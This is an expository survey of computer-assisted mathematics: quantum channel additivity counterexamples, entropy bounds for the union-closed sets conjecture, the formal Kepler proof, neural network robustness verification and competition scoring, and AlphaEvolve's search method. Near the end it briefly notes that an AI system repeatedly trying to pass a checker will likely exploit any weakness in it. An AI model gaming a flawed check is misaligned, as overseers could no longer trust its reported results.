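Each channel alone can produce an output with entropy slightly below ln D. Hastings showed that, for suitable random operations on a large enough system, the shortfall is at most C/D for some constant C. The separate minima then add up to at least 2 ln D − 2C/D. The entangled input gives an output with lower entropy than this when ln D exceeds 2C.

The dimension D has to be large because ln D grows slowly. The benefit of entanglement and the shortfall of the separate channels both contain the factor 1/D, so only the growth of ln D makes the benefit the larger of the two. If C were 3, for example, D would have to exceed 403. *Hastings' additivity counterexample via Dvoretzky's theorem* (2010) reaches the same comparison from a theorem about high-dimensional geometry.

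The proof shows that suitable channels exist without constructing one. Hastings described the relative violation as numerically small, but it also refuted the equivalent conjectures. *Comments on Hastings' Additivity Counterexamples* (2009) uses the violation to derive a channel that can carry more information than the single-use formula predicts.

### A violation that starts at dimension 183

Belinschi, Collins and Nechita (2013), in *Almost one bit violation for the additivity of the minimum output entropy*, worked out exactly where the violation begins for a similar family of random channels. Each channel embeds its input at random in a larger space, made up of an output with k dimensions and an environment, and then discards the environment. Let t be the dimension of the input divided by that of the larger space. As the environment grows, the output with the lowest entropy has one large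 eigenvalue,

a = t + 1/k − 2t/k + 2√(t(1 − t)(k − 1))/k,

and k − 1 equal smaller ones. For the pair of conjugate channels, a maximally entangled input gives one eigenvalue of t + (1 − t)/k² and k² − 1 eigenvalues of (1 − t)/k².

The next table compares the entropies, in nats. A positive difference is a violation of additivity.

| k | t | Sum of separate minima | Entangled input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
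| 2 | 0.11 | 0.964 | 1.369 | −0.405 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.067 | 4.413 | −0.346 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 8.478 | 8.543 | −0.065 |
| 183 | 0.11 | 9.6193 | 9.6192 | +0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 12.785 | 12.642 | +0.143 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 15.174 | 14.509 | +0.666 |

Belinschi and colleagues proved that 183 is the smallest output dimension at which this input reveals a violation in this family, whatever the value of t. As k grows, the difference approaches the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability t, which is ln 2, or one bit, when t is 1/2. The violation can be large, but only at very high dimensions.

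Only the output has dimension 183. *Revisiting additivity violation of quantum channels* (2013) points out that the input and the environment in this result are infinite. *Concentration estimates for random subspaces of a tensor product* (2020) later gave explicit finite input dimensions that are large enough.

Two results from 2026 go further. *Counterexamples to additivity of minimum output p-Rényi entropy of quantum channels* uses a different family of random channels and finds a violation at output dimension 182. An entangled input gives an output entropy at least 0.000477 nats, or about 0.005%, below the sum of the separate minima, which is about 9.595 nats. *Almost One Bit Violation of Minimum-Output Rényi Entropy Additivity* obtains a violation of almost one bit at every Rényi order simultaneously.

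Nobody has shown that smaller channels always satisfy additivity. *Random matrix techniques in quantum information theory* (2015) notes that the maximally entangled input may not be the best one, so another input could reveal a violation at a lower dimension. A specially designed channel might also violate additivity at a lower dimension than a random one.

### Why more runs would not have helped

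Sampling more small channels from Belinschi and colleagues' family could not have revealed the violation. With an output dimension of 2 and t = 0.11, the maximally entangled input is worse than separate inputs by 0.405 nats, and random variation between channels disappears as the environment grows. For this family and this input, the probability of finding a violation is 0 up to output dimension 182. From 183 onwards, almost every channel violates additivity if t is chosen well and the environment is large enough.

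Testing such a channel numerically is difficult. With k = 183, the joint output is a matrix with 33,489 rows. The researcher must also find each channel's separate minimum. This is not a convex problem, because entropy is concave and can have many local minima. As in the search for the natural latents constant, stopping at a poor local minimum can create a false violation. The proofs avoid this problem by bounding the separate minima from below.

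Size was also an obstacle in the search for low Ingleton scores, but changing the objective could avoid the need for a larger search. Minimising the limiting score over distributions with two values per variable is enough to show that the four-atom conjecture fails, because the theorem of Matúš and Csirmaz covers the large distributions. Hastings's argument provides no comparable way to work with small channels.

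A researcher could also have had more warning in the quantum case than in the Ingleton case. The best Ingleton score stayed at −0.0894 as the number of values rose from 2 to 10, which looked like convergence to the true minimum. For the quantum channels in the table, the disadvantage of the entangled input shrinks from 0.405 nats at k = 2 to 0.065 at k = 100. Someone who plotted this difference against k might have suspected that its sign would change, but only after choosing conjugate channels and a maximally entangled input.

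## Proving inequalities with interval arithmetic: union-closed sets and the Kepler conjecture

Numerical tests of the four-atom and additivity conjectures examined individual distributions or channels and left the rest unchecked. Interval arithmetic computes bounds that hold over whole ranges of values, so it can prove an inequality in a few variables that a graph only suggests. Researchers have used it to improve the best known bound for the union-closed sets conjecture and to prove the Kepler conjecture about packing balls.

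### Frankl's conjecture and Gilmer's entropy argument

A family of sets is union-closed if the union of any two of its sets is also in the family. Péter Frankl conjectured in 1979 that every finite union-closed family with at least one nonempty set has an element that belongs to at least half of the sets. The fraction cannot be larger than one half, because in the family ∅, {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, each element belongs to exactly two of the four sets.

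For decades, the best general lower bounds on the share of sets containing the most common element shrank towards 0 as the family grew. According to the survey *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026), little changed until *A constant lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* (Gilmer, 2022) proved that some element of a union-closed family always belongs to at least 1% of the sets.

The proof starts with two sets, A and B, drawn independently and uniformly at random from a union-closed family of N sets. The entropy of A is log N, the maximum for a random choice among N sets. The union of A and B is also one of the N sets, so its entropy is at most log N. But if every element is rare, the union has more entropy than A. For example, an element in 10% of the sets is in the union with probability 19%, which is closer to a fair coin flip. This is a contradiction, so some element is not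 rare.

The exact calculation goes through the elements one at a time. Let x be the probability that A lacks the next element, given which earlier elements A contains, and let y be the same probability for B. The union then lacks the element with probability xy. As before, h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x, here with natural logarithms. If every element belongs to at most a fraction 1 − m of the sets, the average of x is at least m. The argument works if the average of h(xy) is then at least the average of h(x).

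Several groups found the smallest suitable m within weeks. Alweiss, Huang and Sellke (2022), in *Improved Lower Bound for Frankl's Union-Closed Sets Conjecture*, proved that it is enough to check distributions that take one value x with probability m/x and are otherwise 0. For these, the requirement becomes m·h(x²) ≥ x·h(x). With m = 1/φ ≈ 0.618, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, it is

h(x²) ≥ φ·x·h(x).

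This inequality implies that some element belongs to at least a fraction 1 − 1/φ = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.381966 of the sets. Independent samples cannot give a better constant, because if A contained each element independently with probability 0.382, the union would contain each with probability 0.618, and the two entropies would be equal.

### From a graph to a proof

Let f(x) = h(x²) − φ·x·h(x). Alweiss and colleagues plot a constant multiple of f, and their graph touches zero at 1/φ and at 1 and is positive in between. But a graph is drawn from finitely many points, so it could miss a narrow dip below zero.

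To prove that a function f is positive on an interval, a subdivision program computes a range that contains every value of f there. If the whole range is positive, the program accepts the interval. If it finds a point where f is certainly negative, the claim is false and the program stops. Otherwise, it splits the interval in half and repeats the process on each half. Once it has accepted every piece, the inequality is proved on the whole interval. *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families* (Jiang, 2026) uses this procedure in two variables and treats running out of time or memory as a failure to prove the claim.

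On the interval from 0.8 to 0.9, x² lies between 0.64 and 0.81, so h(x²) lies between 0.486 and 0.654. Since h(x) lies between 0.325 and 0.501, φ·x·h(x) lies between 0.420 and 0.730. The computed range for f is therefore −0.244 to 0.234, which doesn't determine the sign of f. The true range is about 0.006 to 0.013. The computed range is much wider because the calculation lets each x in the formula take a different value.

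After five rounds of halving, there are 32 pieces, and the program can accept them all. On the piece from 0.85 to 0.853125, for example, h(x²) is at least 0.5854 and φ·x·h(x) is at most 0.5836, so f is at least 0.0018.

A bound on the slope of f greatly reduces the work. On the piece from 0.85 to 0.875, f is at least 0.0101 at the midpoint. Interval arithmetic shows that the slope there is at most 0.52 in absolute value, and no point is more than 0.0125 from the midpoint. So f is at least 0.0101 − 0.52 × 0.0125 = 0.0036 on the whole piece. With this test, four pieces are enough to cover the interval from 0.8 to 0.9.

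Alweiss and colleagues used a different shortcut between 0.76 and 0.98. They split this range into 96 pieces, with widths of 0.0002 near 0.76 and about 0.0037 near 0.87. Because both sides of the inequality decrease over the range, it is enough on each piece to compare the left side at the right end with the right side at the left end. They computed the values with ordinary arithmetic, but noted that an error of up to 0.001 would not matter and that interval arithmetic would make the check fully rigorous.

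### Why subdivision fails where the two sides are equal

The pieces get narrower towards 0.76 because f gets smaller. f is exactly 0 at 1/φ, since 1/φ² = 1 − 1/φ and h takes the same value at x and 1 − x. No valid lower bound for f on a piece containing 1/φ can be positive, however narrow the piece is. Each round of halving therefore leaves at least one piece unresolved, and the program never finishes.

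The neighbouring pieces also take a lot of computation. At a small distance d from 1/φ, f is only about 0.14d². At d = 0.001, f is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the simple range calculation needs pieces about that narrow. Covering everything farther than 0.001 from 1/φ takes thousands of pieces on each side. The slope test needs far fewer, but it also fails on the piece that contains 1/φ. Even closer to 1/φ, f is smaller than floating-point rounding error, as in the example of Pinsker's inequality.

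Alweiss and colleagues used second derivatives to handle this neighbourhood. Both f and its slope are 0 at 1/φ, so if the graph curves upwards from there to 0.77, f cannot become negative on that interval. The curvature has the same sign as a function L, which they computed at 35 points spaced 0.005 apart. Every value was at least 0.09. The slope of L is at most 15.5 in absolute value and no x is more than 0.0025 from a computed point, so L is at least 0.09 − 0.039 = 0.051 throughout.

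The equality at x = 1 needs a different argument because the slope of the entropy is infinite there. For x = 1 − ε, both sides of the inequality approach 0 as ε does. Alweiss and colleagues divided both sides by ε and used Taylor bounds on the logarithm to show that the inequality holds from 0.98 to 1. They did not need to treat the third equality point, x = 0, because if a variable equals either x or 0 and averages 0.618, x must be at least 0.618.

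*A Useful Inequality for the Binary Entropy Function* (Boppana, 2023) proved the inequality from 0 to 1 without numerical work, by counting the zeros of f. The third derivative of f is a cubic polynomial divided by a positive function. At least one root of the cubic is negative, so the third derivative has at most two zeros between 0 and 1. By Rolle's theorem, a function has at most one more zero than its derivative. Applying this three times shows that f has at most five zeros, counting a point twice if f only touches zero there. The points 0 and 1/φ count twice and 1 counts once, which makes five, so f has no other zeros and never changes sign between 0 and 1. Since f is positive for small x, it is never negative on this interval.

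The equality points are useful in this proof because they account for every possible zero. Boppana found the proof in 1989. Earlier, when he first used the inequality to study Boolean formulas, he had proved a more general inequality in two variables with a computer.

Exact arguments can also cover infinitely many inequalities at once. Raphael Yuster conjectured a version of Boppana's entropy inequality with xᵏ in place of x², which concerns unions of k sets. Earlier proofs covered whole numbers k up to 20. *A generalization of Boppana's entropy inequality* (Ho, 2026) proves it for every real k above 1 by showing that the ratio of the two sides has only one turning point. A subdivision program would have to treat k as a second variable with no upper limit. AI models generated key steps of Ho's proof and helped formalise it in Lean.

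### Improvements beyond (3 − √5)/2

In *An improved lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* (2022), Will Sawin suggested making A and B dependent. As long as each is uniform on its own, the union's entropy is still at most log N, but the dependence can make it larger than for independent samples. Lei Yu and Cambie (2022), in *Better bounds for the union-closed sets conjecture using the entropy approach*, worked out the improvement, partly by computer, and obtained about 0.38234. Jingbo Liu's *Improving the Lower Bound for the Union-closed Sets Conjecture* (2023) used a broader kind of dependence to prove a slightly larger constant. His numerical optimisation suggested 0.382709, but he did not prove this value.

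Costa and Sadhu (2026) proved it three years later in *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture*. They reduced the problem to inequalities in two variables. One of these inequalities becomes an equality at a point inside the region. They used interval arithmetic to show that the difference between its two sides is strictly convex near that point. Since the difference and its slopes are 0 at the point, the difference cannot be negative nearby. They used formulas for the edges, where the slopes become infinite, and boxes with slope bounds for the rest of the region. The smallest lower bound on the difference in any of these boxes was 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

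They then optimised the method further. The new constant is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ below the largest value this kind of inequality can give. At that value the two sides of the inequality would touch, but the smaller constant leaves a gap of at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ around the critical point. Using a smaller constant serves the same purpose as slightly weakening a bound when rounding an SDP certificate. Jiang had proved almost the same constant a month earlier.

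| Fraction of sets | Basis |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gilmer |
| 0.381966 | h(x²) ≥ φ·x·h(x) |
| about 0.38234 | Dependent samples, evaluated numerically |
| 0.382709 | Liu's numerical estimate, later proved by Costa and Sadhu |
| 0.38288525 | Jiang |
| 0.382885255 | Costa and Sadhu |
| 0.382885260 | Limit of the method used in the last two proofs |
| 0.5 | Frankl's conjecture |

The union-closed sets conjecture was still open in October 2026. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of one special case and calls the general proof elusive. Improvements on the bound of (3 − √5)/2 cover less than 1% of the remaining distance to one half. Better numerical work will not close the gap, because the bounds from the last two proofs are already within 10⁻⁷ of their method's limit.

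### How Hales reduced the Kepler conjecture to calculations

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74% (π/√18) of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 with a long mathematical text and three large computer calculations. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a revised proof with the same general outline.

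The revised proof first reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to a few around a central one. Each ball has radius 1, and a ball whose centre is at a distance r between 2 and 2.52 from the centre of the central ball gets a weight of (2.52 − r)/0.52. The main task is to show that the weights never add up to more than 12, the total for twelve balls that touch the central one. A counterexample would have to match one of 18,762 arrangements, each described by a graph.

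For each graph, the distances and angles must satisfy a list of nonlinear inequalities. The program replaces each nonlinear quantity with a new variable, which gives a linear program, and shows that this relaxation has no solution. It also rounds irrational coefficients in the direction that allows more cases. For example, suppose that

x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0.

These conditions imply x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6. Adding 1.42 times the second inequality to the first gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is below 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. The weights 1 and 1.42 are dual multipliers. An ordinary solver finds approximate weights, and a separate program adjusts them until the variables cancel exactly. For about half the graphs, the first relaxation was too loose, so the program had to split the problem into cases.

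The proof also needs nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables, which a program verifies by subdivision. Halving every side of a six-dimensional box produces 64 boxes, so good bounds on each box are essential. Hales and colleagues use first and second derivatives to get these bounds. For x − arctan x between 1 and 2, simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.11 to 1.22. The derivatives narrow the range to between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the function is positive there without splitting the interval.

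Some of these inequalities also hold with equality at a point, which *Certification of Real Inequalities* (2014) describes as common in mathematical proofs. In the Kepler proof, each such point is at a corner of the box. The program checks the equality exactly, then shows that every first derivative has the right sign near the corner. The equality point 1/φ required second derivatives because it lies inside the interval from 0 to 1, so the slope of f at that point must be 0.

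### The referees' verdict and the Flyspeck project

The full proof of the Kepler conjecture did not appear until 2006. Jeffrey Lagarias, whom Hales and colleagues quote, wrote that the referees had checked many specific assertions and found them essentially correct. They reached "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of this proof approach", but the proof was too complex for people to check every step reliably. The journal published it without the referees' complete certification.

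In 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. The team completed the proof in 2014, mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light, but verified the list of graphs in another, Isabelle.

| Part | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | – | about 5 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | over 23,000, after subdividing their domains | about 5,000 processor-hours |
| List of graphs | 2 billion graphs, reduced to 18,762 | a few hours |
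| Linear programs | 43,078 | about 15 hours |

Verifying the nonlinear inequalities took so long because HOL Light proved every arithmetic result as a theorem instead of relying on the processor's floating-point operations. An ordinary program first searched for a suitable subdivision, so the formal proof only had to check it. A second run on different computers took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

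Formalisation led to hundreds of small corrections. The most serious error was in the proof of the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the original text. Hales and five colleagues corrected it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The team also found a bug in the Java program that listed the graphs. The original proof had not run the faulty code, so its list was correct, but an early draft of the revised proof missed two graphs because of the bug. None of these errors made the theorem false. The referees had been right about the approach, though they could not guarantee the details.

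The formal proof verifies the revised version, so it does not show that the 1998 text and code were free of other errors. Hales and colleagues consider the formal proof's weakest point to be the statement about the list of graphs, which they translated by hand from Isabelle into HOL Light. An auditor can compare the Isabelle and HOL Light versions of that statement without understanding the rest of the proof.

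## Neural network verification: attacks, relaxations and rounding errors

The Kepler proof combined linear relaxations with case splits. The same combination can prove that small changes to a neural network's input never alter its answer. Such proofs matter because many classifiers fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Researchers have tried search, relaxation and exact methods on the same networks, so we can compare how often each one determines whether a small change can alter the answer.

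### Two bounds on the worst case

Suppose a neural network scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. An attacker can change each coordinate of a correctly classified input by at most ε. The margin of a wrong class is its score minus the score of the correct class. The network is robust at this input if no allowed change raises the margin of any wrong class to 0 or above.

An attack searches for the largest margin by hill-climbing. In the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), a program repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the margin. If a coordinate has moved by more than ε, the program resets it to the nearest allowed value. Every input it tries gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin, and an input with a positive margin is a counterexample. A relaxation gives an upper bound, which proves robustness if it is negative. When the attack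 finds only negative margins and the relaxation gives a positive bound, it remains unknown whether the network is robust.

The network's units make the problem non-convex. Most verifiers focus on rectified linear units (ReLUs), which take a weighted sum x of the previous layer's outputs and return z = max(0, x).

### The semidefinite relaxation of one unit

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that z = max(0, x) exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0. The equation says that z is either 0 or x, and the inequalities say that it is at least as large as both. The limits l ≤ x ≤ u are equivalent to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Replacing the products x², xz and z² with new unknowns X, Y and Z makes every condition linear:

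z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, Z = Y, X ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The matrix with rows (1, x, z), (x, X, Y) and (z, Y, Z) must also have no negative eigenvalues. For an actual unit, this matrix has rank 1. The SDP drops the rank condition, so it may not be exact, unlike the SDP for gradient descent in high dimensions.

For example, let x lie between −1 and 4, let the output be z − 0.8x, and suppose the network's answer changes if the output exceeds 0.9. The true maximum is 0.8, which the output reaches at both ends of the range and hill-climbing finds easily. The SDP's maximum is 1.025, at x = 0.75, z = 1.625, X = 6.25 and Y = Z = 4.0625. This is above 0.9, so neither method settles the question. Its certificate is the identity

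1.025 − (z − 0.8x) = 0.1(4 − x)(x + 1) + 0.4z(x − z) + 0.1(x − 2z + 2.5)².

For a real unit, the middle term is 0 and the other two are never negative, so the bound is valid. At x = −1 and x = 4, the last term equals 0.225, the gap between the SDP's bound and the true maximum.

The gap arises because the SDP imposes z(z − x) = 0 only on average. An input that is −1 with probability 65% and 4 with probability 35% has a mean of 0.75 and a mean square of 6.25, which are the values of x and X in the SDP's solution. A real unit would have a mean output of 1.4 for this input, but the SDP allows 1.625.

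Bounding z from above by a straight line removes the gap. The graph of a ReLU never rises above the line between its endpoints, so z ≤ 0.8(x + 1), and z − 0.8x is at most 0.8. Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, this bound encloses a triangle, which is the usual linear relaxation of a ReLU. In this example, the relaxation is enough to prove that the answer never changes.

### Several units together

The triangle is tighter than the SDP for a single unit, but the SDP can be tighter for several units because its matrix links them. Raghunathan and colleagues give the example of two inputs between −ε and ε and two units, z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε. The triangles give z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2. These bounds add up to x₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. The SDP gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, and adding the triangles to it does not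 improve the bound.

The SDP bound's advantage over the linear bound grows with network size. For a layer with d inputs, d units and random weights of 1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound grows at least in proportion to d², while the SDP bound almost always grows no faster than d^1.5.

Using the range of each input can also tighten a linear relaxation. Since x₁ is at most ε and ε + x₂ is never negative, z₁ is at most ε + x₂. Similarly, z₂ is at most ε − x₂, so the sum is at most 2ε, the true maximum. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020) found all the inequalities of this kind that a unit needs for the tightest convex relaxation over a box of inputs. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time. Using these inequalities, they verified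 many more cases with a modest increase in computation.

In networks with several layers, the SDP is usually loose. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) explains this by treating the matrix entries as inner products of vectors. In a real network, the vectors for 1, x and z all lie on one line, but the SDP lets them point in different directions. For a related attack problem, Zhang proved that the SDP is exact with one hidden layer under mild conditions. With more layers, a vector that has left the line becomes the input to the next unit, and the further it points from the line, the looser the bound on that unit.

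Limits on the values in each layer keep the vectors closer to the line, because they stop X from being much larger than x². Raghunathan and colleagues computed such limits by interval arithmetic. Without them, their SDP failed to certify more than 90% of test images. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that some constraints obtained by multiplying linear ones together add computing time without tightening the relaxation. For example, squaring z − x for one unit gives X − 2Y + Z ≥ 0, which already holds for every matrix without negative eigenvalues.

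### Splitting units into cases

Exact methods treat the on case (z = x) and the off case (z = 0) separately for each unit. A mixed-integer program does this by giving each unit an extra variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and adding the constraints z ≤ ub and z ≤ x − l(1 − b). Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, these force z = x when b = 1 and z = 0 when b = 0. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again.

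Branch-and-bound starts with a relaxation and splits a unit only when the bound is too weak. In the two-unit example, the triangles give 3ε. Splitting the first unit gives two cases:

- If it is off, z₁ is 0 and the triangle for z₂ gives a bound of 2ε.
- If it is on, the bound is still 3ε, so the program also splits the second unit. With both units on, the sum is 2x₁, and with only the first on, it is x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2ε.

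Checking three linear cases therefore proves the exact bound. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unit that could be on or off, and the general problem is NP-hard.

### Attack and certificate on the same networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel. The percentages are shares of the 1,000 images:

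| Training method | Wrong under PGD attack | Not certified by SDP | Not certified by linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a bound for the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Training against a linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Training against PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The worst-case error of the last network is therefore between 9% and 18%. The linear relaxation was almost useless except on the network trained for it. The SDP was much tighter but took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. PGD came much closer to changing the answer on images that the SDP could not certify than on those it could. A stronger attack might have succeeded on some of the uncertified images.

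Later work has made this approach faster. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite relaxations to tighten bound propagation, which computes bounds layer by layer. It handles networks with more than two million parameters when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change to the input.

An annual competition provides results for attack, relaxation and exact verification on the same cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,080 cases from the safeNLP benchmark. The benchmark has two small sentence classifiers, each with 128 ReLUs. One concerns questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical queries. The task in each case is to determine whether the classification stays the same throughout a box containing the numerical representations of variants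 of one sentence.

| Method | Counterexample found | Robustness proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD followed by relaxation (SuperSimple) | 662 | 161 | 257 |
| Branch-and-bound (α,β-CROWN) | 662 | 418 | 0 |

PGD found a counterexample in every case that had one. The relaxation proved only 39% of the robust cases, and branch-and-bound proved the rest. The time limit was 20 seconds per case, whereas exact methods before 2018 could take hours for one input to a network of about 100 units.

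On safeNLP, the network was robust in all 418 cases where the attack failed. SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the same competition, deliberately includes counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. SuperSimple's attack, which is of the same kind, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Treating a failed attack as proof of robustness would therefore have been wrong in at least 45 of the 60 cases.

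Researchers have also made this mistake with defences they believed in. Raghunathan and colleagues report that new attacks defeated seven defences published at a single conference in 2018, and that another defence lasted only five days.

### What the competition can and cannot check

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 cases on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and gave no incorrect answers. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of that network's cases, although some allow changes to only a single pixel. Networks trained for robustness can be harder. The best tool solved 38 of 60 cases chosen from such networks to cover a range of difficulty.

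A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and an undecided case scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. On safeNLP, the tool NeuralSAT had 963 correct answers and 86 penalties, for a total of −3,270 points.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They usually have no such check for a claim of robustness, so they count it as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On 200 cases with vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had mostly excluded cases in which PGD found one, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's score therefore doesn't establish that all its proofs are correct, though they may be.

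Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation. It reports a property as proved if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the search may miss the true extremes. In 2026 the organisers counted 204 such answers as correct. SobolBox received only two penalties across all its answers, which is evidence that its searches usually work on these benchmarks.

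Rounding complicates even the check of a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware. They therefore scored the results twice, first with an exact check and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of incorrect answers, including those without a valid counterexample:

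| Tool | Exact check | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The number of accepted robustness claims fell by the same 433, so the change of rule turned that many claims from correct to incorrect. Neither rule is fully satisfactory. The tolerant rule can accept a counterexample to a property that holds, for example when an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷. The exact rule may reject a counterexample that worked on the hardware where the tool found it.

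The 2026 rules are a compromise. A counterexample can refute another tool's claim only if it passes the exact check in a fixed reference environment. If it passes only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the other tool receives no penalty.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks in floating point

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ignoring this difference can lead to false proofs. They found inputs to a trained network that contradicted robustness claims from a supposedly exact verifier.

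Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 when calculated from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. Parallel hardware may change the order between runs, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input. Even a verifier whose arithmetic is careful enough to bound the real-number output correctly may therefore fail to bound the output of the deployed network. Szász and colleagues demonstrated such failures for every verifier they tested, using networks designed for the purpose.

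A robustness proof still applies to the deployed network if its safety margin is larger than any possible rounding error. Checking this requires a bound on the error for every order of operations the hardware might use, which is much harder to compute. One alternative is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have known limits. Another is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test cases in C for this. The largest network among them has about 170,000 parameters, far fewer than the largest in the competition.

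### Verifiers that produce proofs

A fast verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature one directly as close to infeasible. It is more practical for the verifier to output a proof that a much smaller program can check. In the two-unit example, the proof would consist of the three cases and the dual multipliers for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the weighted constraints give 2ε in each.

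The checker must itself be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the proof checker built into Marabou, an established verifier, uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since built a formally verified checker. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a branch-and-bound design in which each final case ends with a validated counterexample or a certificate in exact fractions. These certificates can be short, since *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that if a set of linear constraints in d unknowns has no solution, no more than d + 1 of them are needed to show it.

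Researchers can also verify a critical part of a verifier. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides the input region into smaller pieces. They used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that a formal model of the algorithm is correct and always finishes.

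Connecting these proofs to general proof assistants is unfinished. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes software that should eventually be able to import proofs from neural network verifiers, but leaves this for future work. The competition's organisers also eventually want to require a proof with every claim of robustness. They could then check ACT's 200 claims directly instead of relying on other tools to find counterexamples.

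## AI systems that search for bounds and write the proofs

If a neural network verifier outputs a proof, users can trust the result without trusting the verifier. Researchers can use language models in the same way, even though the models make mistakes. A model proposes a worst case or writes a proof, and a separate program checks it. This works only if the check is sound, and a system that tries thousands of times to pass the check is likely to find any weakness in it.

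### How AlphaEvolve searches for extreme cases

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects that get the highest possible score from a program the user supplies. It keeps a collection of programs that produce candidate objects. In each round, it gives a language model some of the best programs, and the model writes variations on them. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs, scores their output and keeps the best for later rounds.

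Each of these programs is usually itself a search method, with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Calling the language model is slow, but a single program it writes can test millions of candidates.

A typical problem concerns a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The autocorrelation of f is the function g whose value at t is the integral of f(x)f(t − x) over all x. The task is to find the largest constant C such that the maximum of g is always at least C times the square of the integral of f. Any such f gives an upper bound on C. For example, suppose f is 2 on the left half of the interval and 1 on the right half. Then g is 1 at t = −1/4 and t = 0, 1/4 at t = 1/4, and 0 at t = ±1/2, with straight lines in between. Its maximum is 1 and the integral of f is 3/4, so C is at most 16/9, or about 1.778.

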